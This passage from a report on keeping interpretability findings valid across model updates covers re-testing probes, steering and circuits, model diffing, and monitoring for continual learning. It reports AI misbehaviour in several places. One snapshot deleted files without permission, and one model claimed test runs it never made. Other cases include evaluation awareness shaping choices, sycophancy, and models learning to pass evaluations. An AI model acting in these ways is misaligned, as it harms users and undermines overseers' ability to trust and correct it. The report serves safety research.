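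If y is the right answer, the squared error is ½(ŷ − y)², and its gradient with respect to dᵢ is (ŷ − y) fᵢ w. Averaging over the new task's inputs and taking a step of size η gives

change in dᵢ = −η × (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) × w,

where

- γⱼ = w · dⱼ is how strongly the new reader relies on feature j,
- Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, which is large when features i and j often occur together,
- βᵢ is the average of y fᵢ, the feature's contribution to the right answer.

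If a feature never occurs in the new data, every Sᵢⱼ and βᵢ is zero, so it receives no gradient. It also receives no gradient if it occurs but the new reader already predicts the right answers, because the bracket is then zero. Otherwise the feature moves along w. It moves furthest when its contribution conflicts with what the reader predicts and when it occurs with other features the reader relies on. In this prediction, overlap means that features are active on the same inputs, not that their directions are similar.

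### One training step with two features

In the invented chatbot, alarming words have the direction (1, 0), intent to harm has (0, 1), and the refusal reader is (0.9, 0.1). Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to rate passages of fiction, using a new reader that starts at (0.6, 0.8) and a step size of 0.1. Alarming words have strength 1 in every passage where they occur. If the right answer for one of these passages is −0.4, the bracket is 0.6 × 1 − (−0.4) = 1, and the direction for alarming words changes by −0.1 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.06, −0.08).

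| New passages | Right answer | Bracket | Direction of alarming words | Refusal score of the novelist's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarming words | Any | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.90 |
| Alarming words, reader already right | 0.6 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.90 |
| Alarming words, no contribution | 0 | 0.6 | (0.964, −0.048) | 0.86 |
| Alarming words, conflicting contribution | −0.4 | 1.0 | (0.94, −0.08) | 0.84 |
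| The same, with intent to harm in every passage | −0.4 | 1.8 | (0.892, −0.144) | 0.79 |

In the fourth row, intent to harm never occurs in the new data, and its direction stays at (0, 1). Its cosine with alarming words still changes from 0 to −0.08 because the direction for alarming words moves. So the relation between two concepts can change even if only one of them appears in the new data. In the last row, both directions move, and the cosine falls to −0.28.

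Real training also weakens the protection for absent features. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, shortens the vectors of absent features. In a deep network, a feature's direction also depends on weights in earlier layers that it shares with other features, so training on those features can change it.

### How well the model's predictions hold

Masip and colleagues simulated the model with 80 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it on five tasks in sequence and averaged the results over five random seeds. They measured forgetting as the average relative loss on earlier tasks, where 0 means no forgetting and 1 means complete forgetting.

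When the tasks used separate features, forgetting was close to zero. When all tasks activated the same features, forgetting was 0.21 if the features contributed identically to each task, 0.33 if their contributions were opposite, and 0.36 if the old features contributed nothing to the new task. In the single step above, opposite contributions led to more forgetting than no contribution. The difference between 0.33 and 0.36 is small, but it fits the researchers' explanation that nothing in training pushes the model to preserve a feature that is active but useless.

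They also trained new readers, which shows whether information was lost or the old readers misread it. With identical contributions, the new readers lost almost nothing. The features had become about 44 per cent longer without changing much in direction, so the old readers received too strong a signal. CKA stayed high and did not reveal the problem, which resembles the shifted alarm thresholds that Shire and Kim found. With opposite contributions, even the new readers lost 0.16. The features had again become longer, but training had arranged them in a way that made them harder to tell apart.

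Adding layers made forgetting worse, and caused some even between tasks with separate features.

The one test on a trained image model gave less clear results. A small vision transformer learned five pairs of image classes in turn, with a separate output layer for each pair. Features that mattered for earlier pairs stayed active, but their contributions changed and accuracy on those pairs fell, as the theory predicts. However, a crosscoder analysis suggested that the features had mostly become shorter rather than moved closer together. Some of this shortening may come from the crosscoder's L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage. When the researchers rebuilt each output layer from the features' current directions, accuracy recovered only on the first pair. Overlap between features mattered more when the model had a single output layer for all ten classes.

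For a language model, the theory suggests running the old version on the new training data, counting how often the feature behind each finding fires, and noting what kind of answer accompanies it. The subject of the data is a poorer guide to what needs re-testing, as Duan's probes for personal information showed. Masip and colleagues did not try such counts on a language model, so for now the counts can help decide which findings to re-test first, but they don't justify skipping any.

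### Writing a finding as a claim that a test can refute

Re-testing a finding requires a record of the exact model version, the layer and token position, the inputs, the test and the result. A claim such as "the model has a refusal direction" is too vague. The independent evaluator METR (2026) gives similar details for capabilities in its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2. It dates its observations to September 23, more than six weeks before publication, states what access it had, and identifies the snapshot it tested as the "Model 3 Early" of another of its reports. Readers can therefore tell that the results concern an early snapshot.

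The next step is to decide what kind of claim the finding makes, because each kind has a different cheapest test.

| Claim | Cheapest test that could refute it | What may still be true if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | Train a new probe on the new version | The concept is in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe misses |
| This direction detects it | Count alarms on stored harmless prompts, then measure AUC on labelled ones | The concept is present along another direction |
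| This direction controls behaviour | Steer the new version, with a random direction as a control | A direction computed from the new version works |
| This route produces the judgment | Run the new version with only the old circuit's edges intact | Other edges carry the same signal |

Many findings contain two of these claims, and it is best to write them down separately.

The kind of update determines which tests are worth running:

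- **After compression**, counting alarms is a reasonable first check for an old probe, provided that the method didn't rotate the residual stream. Claims about control need their own test.
- **After fine-tuning or further post-training**, all four claims can fail independently. The ones to test first are those whose features fire often in the new data with a different kind of answer.
- **After retraining from scratch**, the old directions and edges mean nothing in the new model. The written claim is still useful as a hypothesis, which researchers can test with a direction or circuit computed afresh from the same labelled texts.

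To set the passing range, the researcher runs the test on the old version with, say, 20 fresh samples of prompts and notes the lowest and highest results. An unchanged finding will fall outside that range about one time in ten (2 in 21), so a team that tests 50 findings should expect about five false failures and repeat each failed test on new prompts. Very large samples can make the range so narrow that a trivial change fails, and very small ones can make it so wide that almost anything passes, so it helps to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter in practice.

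### One fine-tuning update and three findings

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the chatbot on conversations from a pest-control company, in which customers constantly write "kill" and "poison" and get helpful replies. Alarming words used to contribute to refusals but now go with answers, so under the theory, every finding about refusal is a top priority for re-testing. A finding about how the model tracks verb forms can wait, because these conversations use verbs in the same way as the earlier training data.

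| | Probe | Steering direction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about version 1 | At layer 15, last token, the probe detects harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones | At layer 12, adding the direction for alarming words makes the model refuse 70% of harmless requests | 300 edges reproduce the model's decision to refuse or answer on 91% of prompts |
| Test on version 2 | Count alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts | Steer on 200 harmless prompts | Keep only the old edges on 500 prompts |
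| Range in version 1 | 12 to 29 alarms | 64% to 76% | 88% to 94% |
| Result in version 2 | 58 alarms | 41% | 89% |
| Control | None needed | Random direction: 3% | 300 random edges: 54% |

When the probe fails, the developer measures its AUC on labelled prompts and gets 0.94, within the old range of 0.94 to 0.96. The probe still ranks prompts as well as before, so only the threshold needs to change. After resetting it, the developer still has to measure how many harmful requests the alarm catches.

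The steering direction also fails, but it has kept some of its effect, since 41 per cent is far above the random control. The developer computes a new direction for alarming words from version 2's own activations and steers with the same strength. If refusals return to about 70 per cent, the direction has only moved. If they reach only 43 per cent, version 2 relies less on alarming words when it refuses, and the explanation "this model refuses because of alarming words" needs rewriting even though the model still has the concept.

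The circuit passes, so the developer doesn't need to extract a new one. Passing is consistent with the steering result, because the same edges can carry several concepts in new proportions. If the circuit had failed, the developer would have needed to do the full comparison of circuits between and within versions, which takes much more work than this test.

### How Anthropic carries findings from one release to the next

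Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe several internal analyses. In these analyses, the company reuses its methods more often than it re-tests particular findings.

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one snapshot from post-training and computed vectors for emotions and personality traits using methods from its earlier research. In one experiment, adding vectors for peaceful or relaxed moods made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding vectors for frustration or caution made such actions less likely, apparently by making the model deliberate more. The researchers ran this experiment on an earlier version in which destructive actions were more common, and Anthropic warns that results from early versions may not fully represent the final one.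 Because the finding is about what controls the model's behavior, it is established only for the earlier version until someone repeats the steering on the final one.

Anthropic compared the base model with the final snapshot on the same texts. The emotion vectors were about equally active in both, while the vectors for rigour were more active in the final snapshot. This shows how strongly each version represents these traits, but not whether the traits affect behaviour equally in both.

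Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. In its description of the method, Anthropic didn't say whether it updated the calibration set as the weights changed. If the activations came from successive checkpoints, a fixed cut-off could have stopped matching the top 1 per cent.

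Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, repeats an analysis from the card for Claude Opus 5. A tool called a natural language autoencoder describes the model's activations in words, and a Claude-based investigator looks for differences between the descriptions and what the model wrote. In one case, the model reported that a game strategy had won in its test runs, but the descriptions indicated that it had never run any tests. All the activations came from an early snapshot, although most evaluations in the card used the final one. Anthropic judged the problems consistent with those of earlier models. The analysis gives no rates for comparing the models, and it doesn't test whether any feature or direction from an earlier release still works.

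A measurement from November comes closer to a repeated test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal state showed that it took the situation for a test and let this affect a concrete choice. The share was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. If the transcripts were independent, the gap between 36 and 43 would be twice its standard error with about 390 transcripts per model, while the gap between 35 and 36 would need about 18,000. The interpretability tools and the judge that scores the transcripts could also be more sensitive in one model than in another, which adds uncertainty beyond sampling.

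cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. For an older model, Anthropic had measured such an effect. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppressing the representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic saw two possible reasons. The model might behave worse outside tests, or wondering about a test might be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. The size of the effect in Opus 4.6 says little about its size in Mythos 5.2, and a higher share of aware transcripts makes it more important to measure again.

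Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its safety argument as numbered claims. One is that experience with earlier models makes unknown severe misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Another rests on the alignment assessment of the current models. The report also lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations. Because the claims are separate, readers can easily see which part of the argument a new kind of update would weaken.

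### Diffing the update or repeating the whole analysis

Model diffing, which looks for what changed between two versions, can reveal behaviours that re-testing old claims would miss because no claim mentions them. Anthropic compares it to software review, in which programmers read the 50 changed lines rather than the million unchanged ones. Anthropic also suggests that diffing might have caught, before release, the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, though nobody can now check this.

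Diffing saves less work than the comparison implies. A single diff can produce thousands of candidate features, of which only a small fraction may matter, and researchers have to steer the model with the promising ones to find out which do. A single run can also miss a feature. The one for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only four of five runs. Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models when it published the work in March 2026.

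A line of code has either changed or not, but fine-tuning can change every weight in a network slightly, so what counts as unchanged depends on the tool and its cut-off. A crosscoder at one layer, for example, would miss a change in how later layers weigh the same concepts. Anyone who re-tests only what the diff flags will also keep any mistakes in the old analysis of whatever stayed the same.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of six updates turns a concept's direction by 10 degrees in the same plane. By the formula cos θ, a probe trained on any one version loses only 1.5 per cent of its separation on the next, so a team that compares each release only with its predecessor sees little change. But by the seventh version the direction has turned 60 degrees, and a probe from the first version has lost half its separation. Researchers should therefore also compare each new release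 with the version on which they made the finding.

Repeating the whole analysis avoids the inherited mistakes and the slow accumulation. But it takes a lot of work and is a poor way to find out what changed, because two analyses of the same version also differ, as the experiments with SAEs and circuits showed. For a fine-tuned version, limited time is better spent re-testing every claim that a safeguard depends on and running a diff to look for what those claims leave out. A full analysis is worth doing if the model was retrained from scratch, several important claims have failed, or the old analysis was not thorough.

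### Models that keep learning in deployment

All of this assumes a fixed version to test. In continual learning, a model's weights change while people use it, so the model people use next month differs from the one evaluators approved. AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from an AI governance group at Oxford, distinguishes this from chatbots that store notes or look up documents without changing their weights. According to the post, as of January 2026, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably still some way off.

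In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant learns from user satisfaction. Some users object to refusals by saying they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to give in, without anyone attacking it. In the feature-reader model, this is a conflicting contribution because the features of a request for an exploit used to go with refusing and now go with helping. This puts pressure on both the features and their readers.

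AIGI proposes limiting how far a deployed model may drift from its evaluated state, re-evaluating it automatically if it exceeds those limits, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests monitoring the model's internal mechanisms directly. If researchers knew which 50 features implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This would take less work than sampling behaviour and might give earlier warning, but AIGI acknowledges that the tools to do it don't exist yet.

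Besides checking that the 50 features still exist, the monitor would have to steer with them or remove them and measure the effect on refusals, because an update can reverse decisions without removing any feature. A drift limit based on activations would have the same weaknesses as similarity scores such as CKA.

Until better tools exist, a developer could save a snapshot at regular intervals and treat each one as a version, running the quick tests on all of them and the slower ones when a quick test fails. The tests would need a lower false-alarm rate than for occasional releases, because a check that wrongly fails one time in ten would raise more than two false alarms a day if it ran every hour. The developer would also need to compare each snapshot with the one that evaluators approved, since changes from one hour to the next are likely to be too small to notice.

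The tests can become training data. AIGI points out that a model that learns from evaluations may learn to pass them rather than to be safe. The developer therefore has to run the tests on saved copies and keep the prompts and results out of the deployed model's training data.
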